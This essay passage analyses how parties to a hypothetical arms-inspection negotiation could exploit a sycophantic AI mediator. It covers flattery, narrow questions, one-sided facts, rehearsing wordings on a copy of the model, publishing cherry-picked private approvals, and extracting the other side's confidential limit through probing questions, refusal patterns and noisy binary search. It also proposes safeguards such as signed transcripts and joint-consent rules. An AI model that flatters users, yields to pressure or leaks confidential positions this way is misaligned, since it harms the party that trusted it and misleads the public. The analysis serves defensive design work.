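The increases were small. When the appeal to past judgements and flattery raised marks, they did so by an average of 3.6% and 1.2% respectively. These averages leave out the combinations in which the mark did not rise, so they overstate the typical effect. The largest increase was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average mark on one set of problems went from 3.88 to 4.19. But flattery might have more effect on a mediator's judgement of whether 12 inspections are reasonable, because that question leaves much more room for opinion than an error in a calculation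 does.

Appealing to past judgements would suit a negotiation that lasts for months. Astria could write, "In our last session you accepted that past concealment justifies closer inspection." If the mediator has no record of that session, it cannot check this claim.

Appeals to sympathy may work better on personal matters than in mathematics. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine models with published weights by adding one line to descriptions of personal dilemmas and to statements that rested on unsupported assumptions. A line asking for reassurance or expressing distress often made the models more likely to side with the user, although the facts had not changed. Astria's delegation could get a similar effect by describing its public's fear of another hidden missile. A mediator should consider that fear, which may well be real, when looking for a deal that both publics will accept,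 but it is not evidence about how many inspections it takes to find a missile.

### Asking a narrow question

A delegation can also get approval by asking a question whose correct answer is yes. In Parikh's table, models said yes 31% of the time when the user named both options and asked whether one was better, but 71% of the time when the user asked only whether to go with one of them.

Since Parikh asked about both options, a yes rate of 71% means models often approved of each. If the two rates add up to 142%, two people who asked about opposite options would both hear yes at least 42% of the time. Astria could ask whether it should go with 12 inspections while Belmark asked whether it should go with 8, and the mediator could say yes to both.

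Both answers may be correct, because both numbers lie within the range the two states would accept. The same is true of more pointed questions. If Astria asks whether 12 inspections would be enough to deter cheating, an honest mediator may have to say yes, although 9 might be enough too. If Belmark asks whether 8 inspections would be better than no treaty, the mediator may also have to say yes. Training a model to be less sycophantic doesn't solve this problem, because the answers are true. The mediator would have to add what the question left out, for example that it has not compared 12 with any other number.

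### Giving only one side's facts

Omission also works on models that are not sycophantic. If Astria mentions Belmark's past concealment but not the plants it has since opened, even a neutral model will judge Belmark more harshly than it would on the full record. A careful mediator would notice that it had heard only one account and ask for the other, but models seem inclined to fill the gap themselves. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models interpreted ambiguous situations at work, at school, between friends and in new relationships. Only 9 of 72 answers left the ambiguity open, while the rest settled on a more definite account of what was happening or what the user should do.

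Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how one-sided argument affects a model's verdict in 15 court cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one appeal judge had dissented in every case, so competent lawyers had disagreed about the answer. The researchers tested 20 model configurations. The same model with more or less time to reason, for example, counted as separate configurations. They gave each one the facts and the legal question, asked which party should win, and then supplied an argument for the other party, written by GPT-5.1.

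When shown this argument in a fresh conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 7% of trials and Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with published weights, did so in 93%. A few of these changes would have happened without the argument, since models do not always give the same verdict twice.

In another version, the model's original verdict was already in the conversation and the argument came as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis expected the models to stick to their verdicts, and some did. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict in 11% of trials, down from 17%. But the rate rose from 11% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 29% to 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning turned off. The researchers attribute these increases to sycophancy, because the user had now openly disagreed with the model.

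These differences suggest that Astria should ask a mediator built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its opinion first, then argue against that opinion if it is unfavourable. With a mediator built on GPT-5.1, Astria would do slightly better to start a new session and open with its argument.

### What changes when the mediator hears both sides

In the main experiment by Suttle and Lillis, four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) served as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 in all. The 20 configurations then acted as judges. In each trial, a judge saw the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by different advocates and placed in random order. The researchers assigned advocates to parties at random, so each advocate should have won about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference.

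The strongest advocate, usually GPT-5.1, beat the weakest, usually GPT-4o, in 63% of trials with one judge, about three-quarters with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, and over 90% with a third. A delegation with better advocates would therefore have an advantage even if the mediator always heard both sides.

The order of the arguments mattered too. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, between 11% and 58% of outcomes changed. The lowest figure, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, may be no more than ordinary variation. Without any arguments, that model gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two identical queries would disagree in roughly 8 to 15% of cases. Order clearly mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because 18% of its outcomes changed even though it gave its usual verdict 97% of the time. A delegation that writes the query can choose whose argument comes first, but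 the better position depends on the model, since some favoured the first party and others the second.

The 58% figure is for GPT-5 Nano with minimal reasoning, which had looked like the hardest judge to persuade because the strongest advocate beat the weakest before it only 63% of the time. Suttle and Lillis suspect that it could not tell good arguments from bad ones. When it was shown only one side, it changed its verdict in 82% of trials. A specification requiring a mediator on which skilled advocacy has little effect could select a model like this one.

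Despite these problems, Suttle and Lillis think that competing arguments largely neutralise sycophancy. A sycophantic model adopts the user's view, but when the prompt presents one argument from each party and the user takes no side, there is no view to adopt. The model may still prefer the more skilful argument, but not because the user holds it.

Kim and Khashabi's experiment supports this. When a user challenged the models with the full reasoning for another answer, they adopted that answer 56% of the time. When they saw the same reasoning side by side with their own, they chose it 44% of the time. Seven of the eight models were more likely to switch when challenged, with GPT-4o Mini as the exception. The side-by-side format also improved accuracy the most, so the lower rate does not merely reflect a bias towards the models' own answers.

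However, Suttle and Lillis inferred the neutralising effect from a comparison between experiments. They did not test a judge that heard both arguments from a user who openly represented one party. In a private session, Astria's delegation could paste in Belmark's argument, add its own and say that it speaks for Astria. The mediator might still favour Astria to please its user, despite having both arguments.

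### Where advocacy ends and exploitation begins

A mediator should respond to some of what a delegation says. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge who never changes their mind gives nobody a fair hearing, but that always siding with the best speaker isn't judging. Mediators and the rules for the delegations that consult them need the same balance.

Bhalla and Gligorić usefully distinguish between a model that changes its answer rationally, because of new evidence or a good argument, and one that yields to social pressure, changing its answer because the user sounds certain even though it has learned nothing new. By this standard, a delegation is advocating when it gives the mediator reasons, and exploiting it when it relies on cues such as sounding certain.

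Suppose Belmark has 24 missile plants and has hidden a missile in one of them, and each inspection covers a different plant chosen at random. With 12 inspections a year, Astria has a 50% chance of visiting the right plant within a year. With 8, it has a 33% chance. This is a reason to want 12, and the mediator can check the arithmetic. Belmark can reply that satellites would catch most violations anyway. But Astria could write "we are certain" whether or not 12 was reasonable, and Belmark could write the same about 8, so the phrase adds no argument that the mediator could check or the other side could answer.

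Some statements fall between cues and evidence. "Experts agree with us" is only a cue unless the delegation backs it with evidence, such as an inspector's name and a copy of their report. Astria's certainty is informative if it comes from intelligence it cannot share, but the mediator cannot distinguish it from a bluff. Leaving out awkward facts is normal in a joint brief, where the other party can supply them, but it misleads the mediator in a private session, where nobody can.

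It is also hard to tell from a model's verdict which kind of influence produced it. Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. In all eight direct contests, the advocates with the summary beat the same model without it, which suggests that legal content matters. But they won only 51% to 68% of trials, and only one of the eight differences was statistically significant by itself. Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare arguments. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The model judges were apparently reacting to something that the graduates did not consider important. The graduates are an imperfect standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

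### How far the results hold for current models

Newer models are less sycophantic on some measures. In the tests by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well below GPT-4o for sycophancy. Using its own classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026.

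Models do worse in conversations written to test for sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models that were current in September. Grok 4.6 failed the fewest of these conversations (26%), GPT-6 Astra failed 27%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the most (64%). These figures are not directly comparable with those from ordinary use, but a delegation looking for approval will behave more like a tester than like an ordinary user.

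Not all of these tactics still work on newer models. Stating a settled position works on nearly every model that Parikh tested, including releases from autumn 2026. So does asking a narrow question about one option. GPT-6 Astra answered yes to 84% of questions about whether to go with an option, but to only 39% when the user named both options and asked whether one was better. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 72% and 38%. Adding a confident "right?" now usually backfires. The marking experiment tested flattery and claimed authority on no model newer than GPT-4.1 Mini, and their effects, which were already small, may have disappeared since.

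One-sided argument moved the best commercial models of early 2026 only a little, at least in a fresh conversation. It moved the models with published weights much more, changing their verdicts in 72% to 93% of trials. This could matter for the choice of mediator, because two governments might well prefer a model with published weights, which they can run on their own computers so that no foreign company sees their secrets.

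### Rehearsing on a copy

A delegation can test its wording before the official session if the mediator runs on a publicly available model. Astria can buy access to the same model, write what it expects the joint brief to say, and measure how often the model backs 12 inspections. It can then draft alternative queries, perhaps with another model's help, and run each one many times. It takes the most effective wording that still looks innocent into the official session.

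Some wordings will look good by chance. If Astria tries 20 wordings ten times each, and the model would back 12 half the time whatever the wording, there is still about a two-in-three chance that at least one wording will win eight or more approvals out of ten. Astria can guard against this by running the most promising wording another 200 times, for a total of 400 queries, which measures its success rate to within about 7 percentage points.

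This is cheap. Parikh's test, which used one-word answers, cost about a dollar per model. Longer queries would cost more, but a government could easily afford them. The results also stay accurate long enough to be useful. When Parikh repeated part of the test on 91 models, the effect of adding "right?" changed by only 4 points on average, and the models ranked almost exactly as before.

Limits on the official channel do not stop a delegation from rehearsing its queries outside it. Even if the parties allowed each delegation only one private assessment a week and let an overseer read every session, Astria would submit the question that had produced the largest framing gain in rehearsal. The overseer would see only a single polite question.

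Practising on a different model works less well, but some tactics still transfer. A delegation that had never used the mediator could safely say that it had settled on its position, since this raised agreement in all but one of Parikh's 106 models. Adding "right?" would be riskier, because it raised agreement by 21 points in DeepSeek V3.2 but lowered it by 42 in Claude Opus 4.6. The best number of points to make also varies by model. In the experiment by Suttle and Lillis, Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the advocate who made fewer points, while the Qwen models favoured the one who made more. Private instructions from the mediator's designers would make its responses even harder to predict.

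Rehearsal is legitimate in itself. Lawyers try out their arguments on mock juries, and a delegation that uses a copy of the mediator to find the weak points in its case may come to the talks better prepared and more realistic. Rehearsal becomes exploitation when the delegation searches for cues instead of reasons, and this happens on the delegation's own computers, where no overseer can see it. The parties could make rehearsal harder by choosing a mediator that nobody can query outside the talks, but then neither could test beforehand whether it treats both sides fairly.

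## Publishing a private assessment as a neutral endorsement

Once the mediator has given Astria a favourable answer, Astria can use it outside the talks. Suppose its delegation says in a private session that the cabinet has settled on 12 inspections, and asks whether that is reasonable after Belmark's past concealment. The mediator replies that 12 is a reasonable demand on the facts Astria has supplied, that it has not weighed Belmark's account, and that 9 might deter cheating as well. Astria's press office deletes the question and everything after "12 is a reasonable demand", and announces that the neutral mediator chosen by both governments has found Astria's position reasonable.

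The quotation is genuine, and Belmark has no good reply. If it rejects 12 inspections, it looks unreasonable. If it publishes its own sessions to show what else the mediator said, it reveals its limit. It could coax the mediator into a favourable answer about 8 inspections and publish that, but then neither public would have much reason to trust the mediator again. If Belmark gives in, Astria gets 12 inspections instead of something near 10.

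### What each audience can check

Most of Astria's own public will see only a headline, so they can check almost nothing. The announcement also makes it harder for Astria's government to settle for 10 later, since voters have heard that a neutral mediator approved 12. Astria may want this, because a government that visibly cannot retreat is better able to hold out.

Allied governments can ask Astria for the transcript, and may have their own intelligence about Belmark's plants. If the mediator runs on a publicly available model, they can also ask a copy the same question. But they still don't know what Belmark told the mediator in private.

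Belmark's ministers can do more, since they can tell their delegation to ask the mediator the same question Astria asked. But they need Astria's exact wording, and they may first suspect their own negotiators, who have apparently failed to persuade a neutral mediator.

Public figures already use chatbots this way. In August 2025 Elon Musk shared a screenshot in which ChatGPT named him as more trustworthy than Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Axios' *Musk-Altman rivalry devolves into lawsuit threats, insults in social media brawl* (2025). Grok, the chatbot from Musk's own company, sided with Altman in the quarrel. Musk had told ChatGPT, "You can pick only one and output only their name," according to NDTV, so the answer had no caveats for him to delete. Forcing a choice can also create a preference that has little basis. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which put each question to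 judge models 50 times, found that making them choose between two answers produced apparent differences in quality where none existed.

The following month, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, did something similar. He disputed a video of an American strike on a boat by quoting an assessment by Google's Gemini that the video was most likely made with AI. His post kept Gemini's caveat that the tools used could not be identified with certainty, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported. Reuters ran the video through a manipulation detector and initially found no evidence of tampering, according to Atlas News (2025). Journalists could not test a mediator's opinion about inspections in the same way, because the video was public and much of what the opinion rests on is confidential.

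### How much a published approval is worth

As an invented example, suppose that half of all demands are strong, meaning that a well-informed neutral would back them after hearing both sides. Suppose the mediator approves 90% of strong demands and 70% of weak ones when a party asks in private, but 80% and 20% when the query is a joint brief. The average framing gain is then 30 percentage points.

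Because a demand is equally likely to be strong or weak at the start, the chance that an approved demand is strong equals the approval rate for strong demands divided by the sum of the approval rates for strong and weak demands. For a joint brief, this is 80/(80 + 20), or 80%. The table also covers the case where a party makes five independent attempts and publishes one approval.

| What the party publishes | Strong demands that could produce it | Weak demands that could produce it | Chance that the demand is strong |
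|---|---|---|---|
| Approval from one joint brief | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| An approval from five tries with a joint brief | almost 100% | 67% | 60% |
| Approval from one private query | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| An approval from five private queries | almost 100% | 99.8% | 50% |

A reader learns almost nothing from an approval picked from five private queries, because almost any demand could have received one. A reader who mistakes it for the answer to a joint brief will think the demand has an 80% chance of being strong when the true figure is 50%. Selective disclosure makes an approval less informative even without sycophancy. In the joint-brief rows, picking an approval from five tries lowers the chance that the demand is strong from 80% to 60%.

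Selective disclosure hides the refusals, which are a sycophantic mediator's most informative answers. One private refusal by itself would lower the chance that Astria's demand is strong from 50% to 25%. If Astria had to publish all five private answers, five approvals would raise the chance to 78%, but four approvals and one refusal would lower it to 48%.

### When repeated answers are correlated

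The figures so far assume that each attempt is independent, but a model that approves a demand once may be very likely to approve it again. If it always gave the same answer to the same query, asking five times would be no better than asking once, and a published approval would still mean a 56% chance that the demand was strong. If it instead repeated its first answer in 90% of cases and answered independently each time in the other 10%, five tries would win approval for 73% of weak demands, only 3 points more than a single try, and a published approval would mean a 55% chance that the demand was strong.

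Correlation between answers also makes a unanimous result weaker evidence. With the same 90% figure, five approvals out of five would mean a 57% chance that the demand is strong, compared with 78% if the answers were independent. A delegation that truthfully reports "five out of five" can therefore mislead readers who count the answers as five separate opinions.

The correlation between answers depends on the model and the question. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether other AI systems had been open about leaving work unfinished. Asked eight times about each of 774 runs, it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the runs. That task mostly required reading a record carefully, whereas a dispute over inspections requires weighing competing considerations.

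Legal disputes are closer to this, and the models' answers to them varied more. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 American appeal cases in which one judge had dissented. They gave each model the facts and both sides' best arguments and asked 20 times, in identical words, who should win, with the models set to vary as little as possible. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Either party could therefore have found a Gemini 1.5 answer in its favour on about half the questions. Newer models seem steadier in Suttle and Lillis's court-case experiment, although the figures are not directly comparable.

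A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme and found no unsound analysis; the models had weighed the arguments differently. An expert who read only the answer Astria published would probably find it competent, and could not tell that Astria had discarded others.

The same study gives a reason to doubt the 80% figure for joint briefs. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%, even though every question included both sides' arguments. If a mediator correctly classified demands as strong or weak 54% of the time, its approval of a joint brief would mean only a 54% chance that the demand was strong. The models were old and the cases unusually hard, but disputes that reach a mediator tend to be hard too.

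Astria can also get around the correlation between repeated answers by rewording its query, since the model may answer a new wording differently. The wording tactics described earlier help most here.

### Whether readers discount a machine's verdict

The manoeuvre would fail if readers treated every published approval as worthless, and some evidence suggests that people distrust AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews studies in which disclosing an AI's involvement often lowered trust. In one, participants preferred AI-written answers until they learned that AI had written them. Another, by Schilke and Reimann, found across 13 experiments that people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI.

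However, readers in these studies were judging AI as a writer, or judging people for using it. Astria would present the AI as a referee that Belmark had also accepted, so some of the AI's authority would come from Belmark's consent. Cheng and colleagues found that people who talk to a model are also poor at noticing its bias.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether readers treat an AI's verdict on a dispute differently when they are told which side asked for it. The nearest evidence comes from a study of news, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026), which showed 40 participants articles with no notice about the use of AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Both notices led readers to check sources more often, and the detailed one had the larger effect but also reduced trust, which the one-line notice did not. A one-line label such as "answer to a question from Astria"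 might therefore make readers more careful without making them dismiss the mediator. But the sample was small, and a published verdict may not give readers any sources to check.

A simple experiment could fill this gap. Every reader would see the same approval, attributed to a neutral mediator. One group would learn nothing else, a second would learn that Astria had asked for the assessment, and a third would learn that it had asked five times. If the second and third groups rated Astria's demand no lower than the first did, labels would be a poor safeguard.

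### The sealed ChatGPT figure

*AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes how one mediator used an AI's opinion without giving either party anything to quote. Myer Sankary was mediating a dispute over a terminated lease. The landlord wanted $550,000 from the guarantor, who would pay no more than $120,000. When the talks stalled, Sankary asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it recommended $275,000. He kept the number to himself and asked whether both sides would agree to accept it, unseen, if they still could not settle. They agreed, resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000. They learned ChatGPT's figure only after signing, and both remained satisfied with their deal.

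The two numbers are very close, but the parties had not seen ChatGPT's, so it cannot have anchored them. According to the account, they settled because they did not want to leave the outcome to a chatbot. If so, the threat of an unknown number led them to settle, and a worse number might have worked as well. One success is also weak evidence of how often the method would fail. If the talks had broken down, ChatGPT would in effect have decided the case, which is an arbitrator's job.

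Keeping the number secret mattered because either side could have exploited it. The landlord could have announced that an impartial AI thought the guarantor should pay more than twice its offer, and the guarantor could have said that the same AI had halved the landlord's claim.

An AI can sometimes produce a plausible figure from a shared record. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* describes taking a model through a summary of the dispute, the possible outcomes at trial, their probabilities and an expected value. In each of 12 anonymised disputes, the model's proposed figure was within 10% of the actual settlement. But the writer had carefully refined the prompts beforehand. If the writer used the same 12 disputes to refine them, the accuracy comes partly from trying prompts until one worked, which is the same fault as selective disclosure. The writer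 also expects parties to distrust a number that seems to have no basis.

### Shopping for credit ratings and audit opinions

Companies selling securities have long been able to ask several agencies for a rating and publish the best one. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in a 2009 model that this can inflate published ratings even if every agency is unbiased. For example, if two agencies are each equally likely to rate a bond one notch too high or one notch too low, the better of their two ratings is half a notch too high on average. Companies gain more from this when a security is complex, because the agencies then disagree more. A mediator's answers likewise vary most on questions where the arguments are closely balanced, and a delegation most wants to win those questions.

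In their model, more competition between agencies makes the problem worse. Having investors commission the ratings reduces the bias but may leave nobody willing to pay for them. In the inspection talks, the equivalent would be for a doubtful ally or the overseer, rather than Astria, to ask the question. Cost would matter less because queries are cheap, but an outsider would need the parties' help to write a good brief.

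In 2008 New York's attorney general tried a different remedy, an agreement that the three largest agencies would charge for their initial reviews of mortgage securities even when the issuer did not hire them, and would disclose which securities they had reviewed. This let investors see when an issuer had consulted one agency and hired another. The market for these securities had largely collapsed by then, so it is hard to tell how much the agreement achieved.

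Companies can also look for a more lenient auditor. Clive Lennox, an accounting researcher, estimated in 2000 that British companies would have received unfavourable audit reports more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to change auditors, which suggests that they succeeded in finding lenient ones. American rules require a listed company to announce a change of auditor within four business days and to disclose recent disagreements with the old one. The company must also ask the old auditor for a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's statements.

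If the company consulted the new auditor about a disputed accounting question before hiring it, it must also disclose the consultation. But the rule does not cover consultations with firms the company never hired, so investors may not learn which other firms refused. The letter is a more useful precedent. A mediator model, or its overseer, could have standing permission to issue one fixed sentence whenever a party quotes a private session: "This answer came from a session in which only one party was heard." The sentence reveals nothing about Belmark's position, although it confirms that the session took place.

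### What mediation law leaves open

The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that a number of American states have adopted, restricts what mediators may report about a mediation. Under the version in the Idaho Legislature's *Prohibited mediator reports*, a mediator may not give a report, assessment, evaluation or recommendation about the mediation to a court or any other authority that may rule on the dispute. The mediator may say whether the mediation took place, who attended and whether the parties settled. According to the drafters' notes in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Uniform Mediation Act*, the prohibited reports would let mediators coerce the parties and destroy confidence in mediators' neutrality.

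The ban stops mediators from giving judges their opinions. It would not stop Astria's press conference because, according to the notes published by the Maine Legislature, it does not constrain the parties. Outside legal proceedings, mediation is confidential only to the extent that the parties agree or other law requires. According to the notes, the drafters tried to write a wider ban on disclosure but gave up because it would have exposed many unwitting people to lawsuits for talking about their mediation with friends or family. That objection is much weaker for two governments with legal advisers, which can write a confidentiality clause covering the press.

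California goes further by restricting the parties as well as the mediator. Under its Evidence Code, quoted in Thurman Arnold's *Want Information About Divorce and Family Mediation?*, neither the mediator "nor anyone else" may submit the mediator's assessment to a court unless all parties agree. But this rule still applies only to courts and similar bodies, not newspapers. The Uniform Mediation Act also defines a mediator as an individual, so a court might decide that the Act does not cover a language model. None of these laws would govern talks between two countries, which would have to write their own rules.

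### Release only by joint consent

The simplest such rule is that neither side may publish or describe anything from a private session unless both agree. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Prohibited mediator reports* makes a similar exception, allowing a mediator to report to a court if the parties agree in writing.

Requiring joint consent for publication gives each side a veto. If the mediator concluded from a joint brief that Belmark's offer of 4 inspections was far too low, Belmark could keep this from everyone outside the talks. To stop either side from waiting to see whom an answer favors before deciding, the parties could agree in advance to publish every answer to a joint brief while keeping private sessions closed.

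A delegation can also break the rule without quoting anyone. An unnamed official from Astria might tell a journalist that the mediator "understands our concerns", which is deniable and nearly as useful as a quotation. If Belmark keeps to the rule, it cannot answer. Under the *Illinois Uniform Mediation Act* (2014), someone who harms another person in a proceeding by disclosing or describing a mediation communication loses the right to keep confidential whatever that person needs to respond. A similar rule would entitle Belmark to publish the question Astria had asked and the caveats Astria had removed. The rule must let Belmark reply without disclosing its own sessions, because they would reveal its limit.

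### Publishing the whole exchange and every attempt

Another approach is to let a party publish an assessment only if it also publishes the question, the full answer and all its other attempts. Researchers face the same problem when they use language models to analyse data, since they can keep changing the prompt until the result suits them. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) cites the researcher Morris, who considers it a significant oversight not to report the number and history of unsuccessful prompts. Under this rule, Astria would have to publish the four refusals it received along with the one approval.

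The parties could also settle for publishing a summary of the mediator's answers. If Astria wants to quote the mediator, the overseer could give it the joint brief 20 times and publish the share of answers in Astria's favour. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that the benefit of repeating a question to a judge model tapers off after about 20 trials. A result of 11 out of 20 would be much harder to present as an endorsement than a single answer that Astria had picked.

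Full publication can weaken Astria's negotiating position, because its questions may reveal what it fears and which concessions it is considering. A delegation might accept that risk for one carefully prepared session, worded to read well. Rehearsal is a bigger problem, because Astria may have tried 200 wordings on a copy of the model before asking the official mediator once. It could then truthfully report a single attempt.

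Scientists try to prevent such selection by preregistration, which means committing to a method before seeing the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to an analysis to be run on a language model that has not yet been released. The parties could likewise submit their questions before the overseer chooses or updates the mediator model. This would make rehearsal less reliable, though tactics that work on nearly every model would still work on the new one. It is also impractical for questions that arise during the talks.

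### Signed records

These rules work only if people can tell a real quotation from an invented one. NewsNation's *Venezuelan official questions validity of recent US strike, citing AI* described the minister's exchange with Gemini as a conversation he "allegedly" had, a sensible precaution with any pasted text or screenshot. Digital signatures can remove this doubt. After each session, the mediator's operator computes a short fingerprint of the complete transcript and signs it with a secret key. Changing even one character of the transcript would change the fingerprint, so anyone with the matching public key can check whether a published transcript is complete and unaltered.

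Each record can also carry a serial number and the fingerprint of the previous record, to expose missing sessions. If Astria publishes session 7 but withholds session 6, the gap is visible. The operator can publish the fingerprints immediately without revealing the transcripts. But Belmark may still learn something from the number of sessions, such as that Astria's delegation spent the night before the vote consulting the mediator.

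A signature proves where the text came from, but not that the question was fair. It could make the manoeuvre more effective, since a signed answer looks more authoritative than a screenshot. The signed record should therefore state, where people are most likely to read it, which party asked, how many sessions that party had held with the mediator and whether the other side had seen the question. A signature also gives no protection against paraphrase, so newspapers and allies would have to learn to ignore any claim about the mediator that came without a record. Both sides would also have to trust the operator, who holds the signing key.

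### Banning private opinions on the merits

The parties could avoid much of this by forbidding the mediator from saying in private whether a demand is reasonable or who has the better case. Astria would then have no assessment to publish. Adri, which does no legal analysis, already works this way.

The mediator could still suggest terms. Bloomberg Government's *A Mediator’s Private Whisper Can Break a Million-Dollar Deadlock* describes the mediator's proposal, which human mediators sometimes use. The mediator offers the same settlement to each party separately, and each says in confidence whether it would accept. If both would, the dispute is settled. The mediator chooses the terms based on what both parties might accept, not on who is right, so the proposal is a poor endorsement of either side's position. If the mediator proposes 10 inspections, the parties can infer only that it thought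 both might agree to 10.

Confidential replies to the neutral's proposal matter here because visible ones, like the votes in Adri, would also let Astria publish that it had accepted and Belmark had refused. Mediation Magazine describes Adri's visible votes as a deliberate departure from the usual practice.

### Whether a ban would remove a useful reality check

The main objection to a ban is that private opinions help people settle. In what mediators call reality-testing, they often tell a party in private that its case is weaker than it thinks. The party can then lower its demands without losing face in front of its opponent. If Astria's cabinet wrongly believes that any neutral would support 20 inspections, someone has to correct it.

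With the figures used above, a sycophantic mediator would privately warn only 30% of parties with weak demands, compared with 80% if it answered a joint brief. The private warnings it did give would still be valuable, and a ban on private assessments would eliminate them.

Better instructions may recover some of the benefit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), telling an ordinary model to put accuracy before agreement reduced how often it agreed with users' stated views from 71.7% to 54.8% on one benchmark. When users pressed it on factual questions, the instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 81.9%. People who talked to the instructed model were also more likely to become less confident in their opinions, although they were not significantly more likely to change them. Lower confidence may be enough to make a delegation reconsider its opening demand.

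Delegations can also get a realistic view of their case without asking the mediator. Astria can ask its own lawyers or AI assistant how a neutral party would see its case, and nobody would mistake their answer for the mediator's. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot moderated people's views even though it was sycophantic. But Astria's assistant would not have heard Belmark's side, and a cabinet that ignores its own advisers might listen to an outsider.

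A narrower ban would keep more of the benefit. The mediator could privately tell each party about weaknesses in its case and ask how it would answer them, but never discuss strengths or give an overall verdict. For example, it might ask Astria why 12 inspections are necessary if satellites would catch most violations. Astria would have little reason to publish that question. A party could still announce that the mediator had examined its case and found only minor problems. To make that harder, the mediator could raise the same number of objections with each party every time and never rank them by seriousness.

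## Questioning the mediator to learn the other side's confidential position

Forbidding private opinions on the merits would not protect what Belmark has told the mediator in confidence, especially Belmark's limit of 12 inspections a year. Astria could find that limit by asking ordinary questions in its own private sessions, which encryption and passwords don't prevent. It doesn't need to break into the mediator's computers, steal a transcript or hide instructions in a document. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), which tested how well AI agents guard their users' secrets, likewise distinguishes hijacking a model with planted instructions from wearing it down with probing, flattery and false urgency.

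### How a secret gets out

The simplest leak is direct disclosure. Most models learn from conversations with one user at a time. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), such a model has no reliable record of which information belongs to whom when a conversation contains material from several people. If Belmark's limit helps explain why the talks have stalled, a model trained to be helpful may reveal it when Astria asks about the delay.

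Hypothetical offers are harder to guard against. If Astria asks whether 11 would be worth proposing, a yes or no reveals whether Belmark's limit is above or below 11. Steering parties away from hopeless offers is part of a mediator's job, so a model eager to help the questioner will seldom refuse to answer. Astria can also prompt a correction by saying something false. If Astria writes that it understands Belmark would accept 15, a helpful mediator may advise Astria not to count on that.

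A mediator that declines to answer can still reveal the answer through its tone, for example by encouraging an offer of 11 but being evasive about 13. In an example from Li and Shi, an agent selling a used car says that the owner "seems pretty motivated", which invites a low bid without naming a figure. Training on users' approval rewards this sort of warmth.

The mediator's proposals can also reveal a party's limit if the other side knows how the mediator chooses them. If Astria knows that the mediator always proposes the midpoint between the limits, it can double a proposal of 10, subtract its own limit of 8 and get Belmark's limit of 12. The mediator could instead pick at random from the acceptable numbers, 8 to 12, so that a proposal of 10 shows only that Belmark's limit is at least 10. But an obliging mediator might draw again whenever Astria disliked the result. In ten draws, there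 is an 89% chance that 12 comes up at least once, and because no higher number can come up, Astria could then guess that 12 is Belmark's limit.

A mediator can reveal a secret by refusing to answer, if whether it refuses depends on the secret. Suppose the mediator denies wrong guesses but won't comment on right ones. Astria asks whether Belmark's limit is 14, then 13, and the mediator says "no" both times. Astria then asks about 12, and the mediator says it cannot discuss confidential matters, so Astria can infer that the limit is 12. A model that avoids disappointing people is prone to answering this way because it refuses only when it must.

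Sycophancy also makes some answers less accurate, but Astria can compensate by asking more questions.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose Belmark's limit could be anywhere from 0 to 100 and the mediator truthfully says whether Belmark would accept a given figure. Astria asks about 50, then about 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After seven answers the range is 100/128 wide, or less than 1. Astria starts the inspection talks with more information, so four answers are enough if the limit is a whole number from 4, Belmark's opening offer, to 19, just below Astria's demand. Astria learns that Belmark would accept 12 but not 16, 14 or 13, so the limit is 12.

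Errors slow the search down. If each answer has an independent 25% chance of being wrong, it carries 1 − H(0.25) bits of information, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty that the errors leave. H(0.25) is about 0.81, so each answer carries about 0.19 bits. Identifying one of 100 equally likely values takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, so the search needs at least about 35 answers on average. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes such a search as sending the hidden number through a noisy channel, and *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that clever questioning cannot overcome this kind of limit. Near certainty about the result requires even more answers.

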